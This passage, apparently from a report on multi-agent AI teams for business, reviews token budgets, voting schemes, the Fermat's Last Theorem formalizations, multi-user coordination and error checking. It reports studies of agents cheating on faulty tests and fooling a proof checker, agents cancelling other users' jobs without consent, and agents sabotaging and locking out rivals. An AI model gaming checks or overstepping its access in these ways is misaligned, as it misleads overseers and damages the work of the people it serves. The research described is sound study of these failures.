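None of these teams had been trained to work together. *Gaia2* points out that a model trained for long solo work may gain little from a team, because coordination adds overhead to something it already does well. Yan reports that agents assume their helpers know things they were never told, and that helpers don't pass on discoveries that other helpers need. He attributes the second problem to a lack of training in situations that required sharing. Developers can fix this, so future teams may show smaller losses than those measured in 2025. But developers are also improving the single agents that teams have to outperform.

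The best team size is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which had teams build applications, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, though the total kept rising with every agent added. Neither result shows what happens with hundreds of agents on work that a program can check. The agents in each of these teams also shared one goal, whereas each agent in Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen's *Worse Together* (2026) serves a different person.

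*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why some teams with a fixed budget do better than their members and others collapse. It attributes the difference to messages that fill up the context and agents that share weaknesses. Its evidence is a small synthetic check and the results of Kim and colleagues, so it helps explain their findings but doesn't confirm them independently.

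### Are the gains only extra tokens?

Much of the gain from using teams probably comes from the extra tokens they use. Anthropic gave that explanation for its own team, and in several of the comparisons that limit the budget, one agent does as well as a team or better. The main exception is Finance-Agent, where every type of team beat the single agent by more than 50%. Even if the centralized teams there used three times as many tokens, it isn't clear that a single agent could have gained 28 points with the same number.

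This is because an agent can't always make good use of more tokens. In mid-2025, Anthropic's lead agent had a context window of 200,000 tokens, so on its own it would have run out of room long before reading about hundreds of board members. Splitting the reading among separate helpers got around that limit. Windows of a million tokens have since weakened this argument for teams but not removed it, because accuracy falls well before a window is full.

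The comparison also depends on which tokens are counted. In a pilot by Yang and Shi, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Giving a team the same total number of tokens as a single agent puts the team at a disadvantage, because each of its agents has to read the same instructions. Yang and Shi matched only output tokens, so the team's repeated reading didn't count toward its budget. A company pays for both input and output, usually at different rates, so it should compare the total bill.

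The manufacturer could run a fair trial by testing a single agent and a team on 50 past supplier files, with the same budget for each. The single agent could use the extra money to check its work in a fresh session or make a second attempt on a copy of the finance system. If the team still gets more records right, its budget alone doesn't explain the gain.

The team might also be worth paying for if it finishes sooner, which these comparisons of success rates don't measure. But a company that has to add 200 unrelated suppliers by Friday doesn't need a team to save time. It can run 200 single agents in parallel, one per supplier, and they need to communicate only if two suppliers turn out to be the same firm.

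## Large teams on work that can be checked: a million-step puzzle and Fermat's Last Theorem

Kim and colleagues tried teams of at most nine agents. Much larger groups have since finished far longer jobs. In November 2025, one system made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without a mistake. In 2026, teams of agents twice wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check from beginning to end. Each small piece of these jobs was clearly right or wrong, and the software could easily discard most of the wrong ones.

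### One agent per move

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't sit on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but almost always failed with more disks.

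Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Most of the researchers work at the Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company. Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

1. **One-step agents.** Each agent makes a single move. It receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure to follow. If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the smallest, the agent moves disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. It returns its move and the new position.
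2. **Discarded answers.** The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. **Voting.** Several agents work on the same move separately until one answer has k more votes than any other. The system accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next group of agents.

Only the position and the last move carry over from one step to the next, so an agent's context is as short at move 900,000 as at move 1. It also contains no record of earlier mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that such a record can cause new ones.

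Discarding long or badly formatted answers helps because they tend to be wrong more often. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. The format check also requires all 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, so an answer that leaves out a disk is discarded before the vote. Developers often write software to repair badly formatted answers instead, but when Meyerson and colleagues tried that, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

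### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each agent gives the right answer with probability p, and all agents that err give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the incorrect votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and its mirror image has k more wrong ones, so the original is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. That ratio is the same for every sequence, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. Written as a probability, the success rate per step is:

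1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For a run of s steps that must all succeed, this figure is raised to the power s. With p = 0.99, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are:

| Required lead (k) | Wrong decisions | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

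Errors compound quickly over long tasks, but voting can reduce the error rate faster than the number of steps grows. Each increase of one in k makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer but adds only about one vote per step. A billion steps would need k = 6 for a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99% of the time, so the researchers could use k = 3. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run, and the one full run was perfect.

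The steps have to be small. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time, with a 99% chance of getting each move right (p = 0.99), only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the rest would still have to be paid for. By the researchers' cost formula, the whole puzzle would then cost roughly 17,000 times as much as with one move per agent. With 100 moves per agent, it would cost about twice as much as with one.

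### What the voting formula assumes

The agents' instructions included the procedure for solving the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one, and that a short program can solve the puzzle. Business processes rarely consist of a million identical steps that follow a two-line rule, and a company that has such a process should use a program instead of agents.

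In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to split a problem into smaller ones. They multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. The result is modest, and multiplication is far easier to split than a contract negotiation.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the agent's most likely one. If an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting with k = 3 picks the right answer just 23% of the time, and raising k lowers that further.

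Finally, the formula treats errors as independent. The researchers tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But a sample of that size would probably miss a problem that affects one step in 100,000, and the full run had at least one such problem. At step 10,241, the only legal move was to move disk 2. Some agents read the list of disks on its peg from the wrong end, thought disk 14 was on top, and put disk 13 on it. The agents needed 18 rounds of voting to settle on the right move. If slightly more agents had misread the list, the run would have failed there, regardless of the average error rate.

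The researchers call their result a "multi-agent advantage", but these agents barely resemble the teams in the Google and MIT study, because they don't discuss anything, divide the work or specialize. The system could equally be described as one model that starts afresh at every move and answers each question several times.

### From voting to checking

When a program can check whether work is correct, it can find a single success among many attempts, so the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. Formal mathematics has such programs.

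Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that build on a large body of earlier work. Formalizing the proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows logically. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and cite published results, so mathematicians expected the formalization to take years.

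In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sometimes told the agents which parts to do first, but people wrote none of the mathematics.

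### Why the early attempts failed

Claude's first attempts at the theorem made some progress, but the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The checker couldn't prevent this because it could only test whether a proof was valid and had no way to determine which proof the team needed next.

The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University designed. Prove2Me stores the plan as a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a hard statement into easier ones or look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse. An agent that has lost its earlier context can find its place by looking at the graph.

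The graph also reduces how much agents need to know about each other's work. Once the team has fixed the exact wording of a lemma (a smaller theorem that helps prove a larger one), an agent can rely on it before anyone has proved it. The agent that proves it later doesn't need to know what it is for. Agents also don't have to match each other's style, as they would for the drawings in Yan's Flappy Bird example, because any valid proof of the lemma will do.

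Someone still has to choose the right lemmas. Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days looking for one, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes a false lemma that passed this check on the last day. A different agent caught it by calculating a case that the first agent had only argued about.

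### What the checks established

After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the proof still needed an independent re-check, because the platform checks each proof separately and takes the statements it depends on as given. Errors in how the pieces fit together could in principle have gone unnoticed. When a person on the team asked whether the theorem was now formalized, an agent explained this and recommended saying "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

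The team then recompiled all the proofs outside the platform as one project, and two outside programs checked the result. One of them also confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem and not a subtly different one, which matters because a proof checker would accept a valid proof of either.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran one of these programs himself. He reports in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that "it checks out". He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the proof about the theorem, which hardly anyone doubted, but that it shows how much existing mathematics AI can now formalize. His own project has £1 million over five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more in its 11 days.

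A valid proof can still be repetitive and hard to maintain. According to Claude's assessment, quoted in Anthropic's timeline, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of other lines in the project, and more than 300 files restate the same basic lemma. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Lean checks only logic, so nothing pushed the agents to write tidy, reusable code. A company that judges its agents only by whether the tests pass could end up with software that works but is expensive to maintain.

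### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second proof of the theorem, published in November. This time Anthropic wanted to know whether a much larger team could prove it without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction.

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
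| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Direction from people | Occasional | None during the run |

One agent led 999 helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with some encouragement.

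Every agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Anthropic had first put all the agents on one machine, but more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes and couldn't see each other's files, so Anthropic gave them a shared database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A database can handle many agents writing at once, so two helpers that try to claim the same task needn't both do it. It also means the lead doesn't have to relay every message between 999 helpers.

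Agents submitted proofs to the team's shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them. The other agents could therefore build on accepted proofs without rereading them.

The November team started with far more help than the September one. It received 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also received a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had proved. The milestones settle much of the planning, the part of the work where Malay and colleagues found that a human-written plan helped agents most. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment", and it shows how well a large team can carry out a good plan more than how well it can make one.

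It is also unclear how much the extra agents contributed. The November run was about nine times as fast. Roughly a threefold gain came from using a third of the tokens, which may be due more to the newer model and the head start than to team size. The other threefold gain came from writing tokens faster. That is a small gain for going from dozens of agents to 1,000, and it suggests that many helpers spent much of the run waiting, reading or running Lean's checks. Anthropic didn't report a run with a smaller team working from the same 60 statements, which would have settled the question.

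Smaller groups can also do this kind of work. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize another well-known result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days. Their agents also worked together through Prove2Me.

### Searching for software flaws

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) show how much the type of work matters. In one, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and another agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new.

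Anthropic compared them with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code:

| | Cooperating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core code |

The cooperating agents had about four times the budget, so the raw totals exaggerate their advantage. They also had more places to search, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the core code. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal in tokens per flaw. The extra flaws may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search rather than from cooperation. Independent agents with the same freedom would have made a better comparison.

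The agents on the forum built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, but they missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A company looking for flaws in its own software would benefit from using both methods.

This job suits a large team because one agent's mistake does little harm to the others. If an agent misses a flaw, another can still find it. The check was weaker than Lean's, though, because a language model made the final judgment and could have accepted a false alarm or rejected a real flaw.

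### Building a game

In the other experiment, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Some teams had no set structure, some had a list of roles such as artistic direction and play-testing, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, their screens were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. The choice of structure made little difference.

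The models differed in how well they combined their code. To change the shared program, an agent submits a pull request, and the change takes effect only after the request is merged.

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** merged few of their changes, and the share fell steeply as teams grew. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unfinished. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.
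- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

Newer models coordinate better, so the merging problems of early 2026 may not last. But even though Sonnet 5's changes merged well, they produced a poor game. A program can detect whether two changes conflict, but the agents had no comparable way to check whether the game was fun, or even whether a beginner could understand the screen.

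The game also had no equivalent of the 60 statements in the November proof. Nobody had specified what each part should do before 80 agents began to build it. A precise specification might have helped as much as a better checker, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Which business tasks have a strong checker?

Software comes closest when good tests already exist. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system's core for three types of processor, a demanding test that the agents didn't write.

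A newsletter from the company TinyFish describes another case, in which hundreds of Claude agents translated about 750,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into a different programming language. Two agents reviewed each file, and others kept making corrections until the code passed the existing tests. Because those tests predated the project, the agents couldn't tailor them to their own mistakes.

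Much office work allows only part of this. These are some examples from the manufacturer's point of view:

| Task | What a program can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 1,000 supplier records to a new system | Every field matches the old record | Errors that were already in the old record |
| Matching payments to bank statements | Every amount has a match and the totals agree | A payment that the company never owed |
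| Planning delivery routes | Every order has a truck and no truck is overloaded | A customer who is never there on Fridays |
| Reviewing a contract | Every quoted clause appears in the contract | A risky clause that the agent overlooked |
| Choosing a supplier | Prices and dates match the offers | Whether the supplier will prove reliable |

The checks in the first two rows are nearly complete, so a company could let many agents work in parallel and accept whatever passes. In the last two rows, the checks cover only the easy part of the work, so someone would still have to decide which of the agents' answers to trust.

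Even a strong check needs a correct requirement. If the company tells the program that contracts above €500,000 need the director's approval when the real limit is €50,000, every agent can pass the check with a wrong result. The Fermat teams could compare their theorem with a trusted public statement of it. Few companies have such a reference for their own rules, so a person who knows the process should read the checks before a large run begins.

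Where no checker exists, voting can help with small questions that have one exact answer. Suppose the manufacturer wants to read the bank account number from each of 1,000 scanned contracts, and an agent gets 99% of them right. Reading each contract once would leave about ten wrong numbers. Voting at k = 3 takes about three readings per contract and raises the chance of getting all 1,000 right to 99.9%, but only if the errors are independent. If a contract lists an old account above the new one, all copies of the model may pick the old one, and voting would not catch the error.

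## Teams whose agents serve different people or copy one another

The 1,000 agents that Martin describes all worked toward one theorem, but agents in a company often work for people who want different things. The purchasing department's agent may try to pay a new supplier today while the treasurer's agent tries to keep the cash until Friday, and both draw on the same account. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers have built most systems to satisfy one main user, which probably leaves agents poorly prepared for such conflicts.

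### One coordinator or one agent per person

In autumn 2026, Paliskara and colleagues compared two ways to serve a group of people whose requests compete. One is a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests. The other is a team, in which each person has a separate agent that starts with only that person's request and can message the other agents. The researchers also tested silent teams, whose agents couldn't send messages.

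The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario. (Three of the settings, with 74 scenarios, form a new benchmark called MAMUBench.) These are the results for the two Claude models:

| Setting | What the users share | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight jobs | A budget of tokens | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
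| Software release | Machines that test code changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Group orders | A food order or trip booking | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

For overnight jobs and software releases, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out. For group orders, it is how often the final order honored one user's special request.

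The coordinator did better every time. The researchers picked tasks that a single agent could handle, so that failures would reflect poor coordination. In the clinic, they selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could complete about 80% of the time, which somewhat favors the coordinator in the comparison.

### Four researchers and one budget

In one of the overnight scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting on a shared computer cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

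| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests for a product launch | 72 million | Executives will ask about every gap on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments for a paper | 54 million | He wants them tonight, but the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | A data project in two stages | 90 million | Friday is fine |

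All the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes. At their planned speeds, they use 320,000 tokens a minute together, so the budget would last a little over five hours. But the jobs take about 15 hours, so if nobody steps in, nearly all the money is spent on work that never finishes.

A sensible plan is to cancel Omar's and Rosa's jobs immediately, run all 40 of Nadia's tests, and use the remaining tokens for five of Viktor's experiments. This plan takes 99 million tokens. The five experiments are worth about 80% as much as all ten, because the scoring gives later ones less credit. Cancelling immediately matters because every half hour that those two jobs keep running uses 5.4 million tokens, as many as one of Viktor's experiments.

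A coordinator that reads all four requests can see whose work should go first. When each person has a separate agent, Rosa's agent knows that Rosa can wait but doesn't know that Nadia can't. The agents can see every job on a dashboard, message each other, and cancel other people's jobs. But one of them still has to ask what each job is for, and three of the four have to give something up early in the night.

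Across all 25 overnight scenarios, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the optimum and Sonnet 5 teams 12%. Silent teams reached only 7% and 2%, so the messages helped. Sonnet 5's coordinator reached just 32%, so rationing the budget was hard for one agent too. The researchers chose each job's value, but when they tried 1,000 other sets of values that kept the same order of priority, the coordinator still won in about as many scenarios.

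Many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen (one or two agents per team). GPT-5.6-sol's share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Low participation was associated with low scores, as were starting late and using tokens on jobs that never finished.

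The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent from those users' agents about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. A company that judged its agents only by total output would therefore reward them for canceling colleagues' work without asking.

### Urgent patients at a full clinic

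In the clinic, 17 to 52 patients phone during one morning, and each has a separate agent. Dennis Ashfold, aged 77, takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A dentist has just given him an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong, and according to his chart, he needs a blood test the same day. No appointments are free, so an agent has to move somebody's routine review, give Dennis the slot, and find the other patient a new time.

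In the easy version, Dennis explains all this in one call. In the scattered version, he only asks to move next week's test. More than an hour later, his daughter Karen calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions his antibiotic in passing.

| Model | Easy: team | Easy: coordinator | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
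| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

For the two GPT models, most of the gap appeared when the facts were scattered. GPT-5.6-sol's team trailed by 4 points in the easy version and by 36 in the scattered-facts version.

Opus 5's team had a different problem, because it did no better when each patient explained everything in one call. In the scattered version, it missed 1,034 of 4,180 urgent patients. In 80% of those cases, some agent had all the necessary facts by the end of the morning. In 57%, the agent that last dealt with the patient already had them but still didn't make a proper booking. These agents mostly offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested something else, such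 as a waiting list or the emergency department, and they had all the facts for fewer than half of the patients they missed.

Letting agents message each other didn't always help. Opus 5's agents succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message each other and 81% when they couldn't. Without messaging, they still had the shared calendar and could leave notes on a patient's record, which may be enough for this kind of work.

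### What closed the gap

The best remedy in the clinic was three extra rules for every agent:

- Before sending an urgent caller away without a booking, read the chart again and look for a routine appointment to move.
- Act on news about a patient even if it comes from somebody else, such as a relative.
- Make the booking before ending the call.

Success across both versions rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams overtook their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%. But the coordinators never received the new rules, so this doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator with good instructions.

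For overnight jobs, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, its team beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. This comparison is also uneven, because the lead was warned that "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody", while the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone."

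A lead without clear priorities can make a team perform worse. In the hardest software release, where the test machine had time for only three of the four changes, adding a lead with no further guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. With no lead, telling every agent the release manager's order of priority raised the score to 97%. Sonnet 5 reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when its agents were also told that the owner of the last change must stand down. That extra rule lowered Opus 5's score to 83%. Each result with an explicit order of priority comes from only four or five runs, but the results suggest that a company should retest its instructions whenever it changes models.

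Group orders needed a change to the software. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius can't eat gluten, but he has asked the others not to spend the budget on an expensive gluten-free dish for him, since two side dishes are enough. An agent trying to accommodate him could easily order the dish anyway.

Messages reach an agent only between its turns, so an agent can place the order while a request is still waiting. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its context in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then reran failed orders with the order button blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns of the same orders without the block. Giving one agent sole control of the button made almost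 no difference.

### Is it ability or instructions?

In the clinic tests, the same models did far better with a page of extra rules, which is strong evidence that instructions help. But the researchers wrote those rules to fix specific failures and tested them on the same scenarios. One rule tells agents to look for a relative's record under the caller's family name, which is exactly what Karen's call requires. A company that doesn't yet know how its agents will fail can't write such precise rules in advance.

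Instructions also help only partly. In group orders, house rules required agents to get another agent's approval before changing its user's items. With these rules, the team's success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinator's 88% and 75%. Agents still broke the approval rule, and more than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

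The Claude models might also have done better with reasoning. The researchers switched it off for group orders and software releases and didn't request it in the other two settings.

The gap therefore seems to come mostly from unclear responsibility, which instructions can fix, and partly from agents not acting on information they have. A company with one finance system can avoid much of the problem by using a coordinator. This would also save tokens, because the Opus 5 teams used almost two thirds of the tokens needed to run every arrangement once. It isn't possible when the agents belong to different companies, as when the manufacturer's agent negotiates with a supplier's.

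### Pooling what each agent knows

Agents can fail to work together even when they share a goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models programming together did worse than one alone. Anthropic tested a simpler skill, telling teammates something they don't know, in the report that described the game-building teams.

Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while the facts that favored the right one were spread among individual agents. For example, suppose all four know that supplier A is cheap and fast, but one agent also knows that A is close to bankruptcy and another knows that it failed a safety inspection. The group will choose well only if both agents speak up and the others take them seriously.

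After discussing and voting, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Those groups did worse than chance because the facts all the agents shared favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups have the same weakness, because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

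The difference between models here seems to come from ability, or at least from training, since Mythos 5 did so much better at the same task. But telling agents to trust other agents more could backfire. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. At the highest rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

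Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one team, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. That is harmless, but in another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. If 50 copies of an agent all decide to pay suppliers on the first of the month, the company could run short of cash even though each payment is reasonable.

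Conflicting orders can turn agents against each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about each other. The agents assumed somebody was sabotaging them, so they locked each other's accounts and planted disguised programs that shut down their rivals' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or never ended.

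### How cheating spreads

Agents that share a record of their work can also pick up bad behavior from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models, and specified the predictions and analyses in advance.

Each agent had to write a short program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong. As a simplified example, a calculator test might require 2 + 2 to return 5. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, such as by making the program return 5 whenever both numbers are 2. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

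When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file showing their teammates' programs, each labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the file contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheating program labeled "accepted".

The label acted partly as permission, since agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labeled as accepted in the file than when it was labeled as rejected. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file and were not told this.

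But rejecting a cheat isn't enough, because a cheat in the file also shows agents a method that works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see six neighbors' unlabeled programs. Vaid instructed one agent to cheat from the start. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But on a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

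Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time. New agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty file.

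About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6-luna, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

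### Teams graded by a weak check

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in a team of research agents at Google DeepMind. One agent found a way to fool the program that checked mathematical proofs, and the false proofs spread through a library that the agents used to learn from each other's accepted work. The Fermat teams shared accepted proofs too, but an outside program confirmed that the September team had proved the intended theorem.

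A manufacturer could create the same problem without noticing. Suppose 50 agents move 1,000 supplier records to a new finance system, and the only check is that every record has a bank account number in a valid format. One agent can't find a number, so it makes one up in the right format, and the system accepts the record. Other agents find that record when they look for examples of how to handle missing data, and they do the same. After a day, there could be dozens of invented numbers, all marked as correct.

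This makes a weak check more dangerous for a team than for a single agent. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in teams with a common goal. These teams got more done than agents working alone but behaved less well.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the supplier records, a hidden test could compare each account number with the signed contract. The company should also let agents report a missing number before the system accepts anything, because later warnings help much less. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

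The company could also stop the agents from seeing each other's work, but it would lose any useful tricks they might have shared. Copies of the same model could still find the same shortcut independently, so the company would need to check the account numbers anyway.

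## Where errors enter long runs and what checking costs

Somebody has to check those account numbers, which takes time the company hoped to save. Checking takes less time if the company knows where long runs usually go wrong. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their first error. In the typical failed run, that error came early but did not show until near the end.

### Two changes in 98 actions

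In the Alex Turner run, the agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming the account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who looked only at changes to shared systems would have had two actions to check instead of 98.

The run went wrong when the agent decided to rename an account instead of looking for Alex in the staff directory. Restarting the run from just before that decision would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

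### Finding the first error

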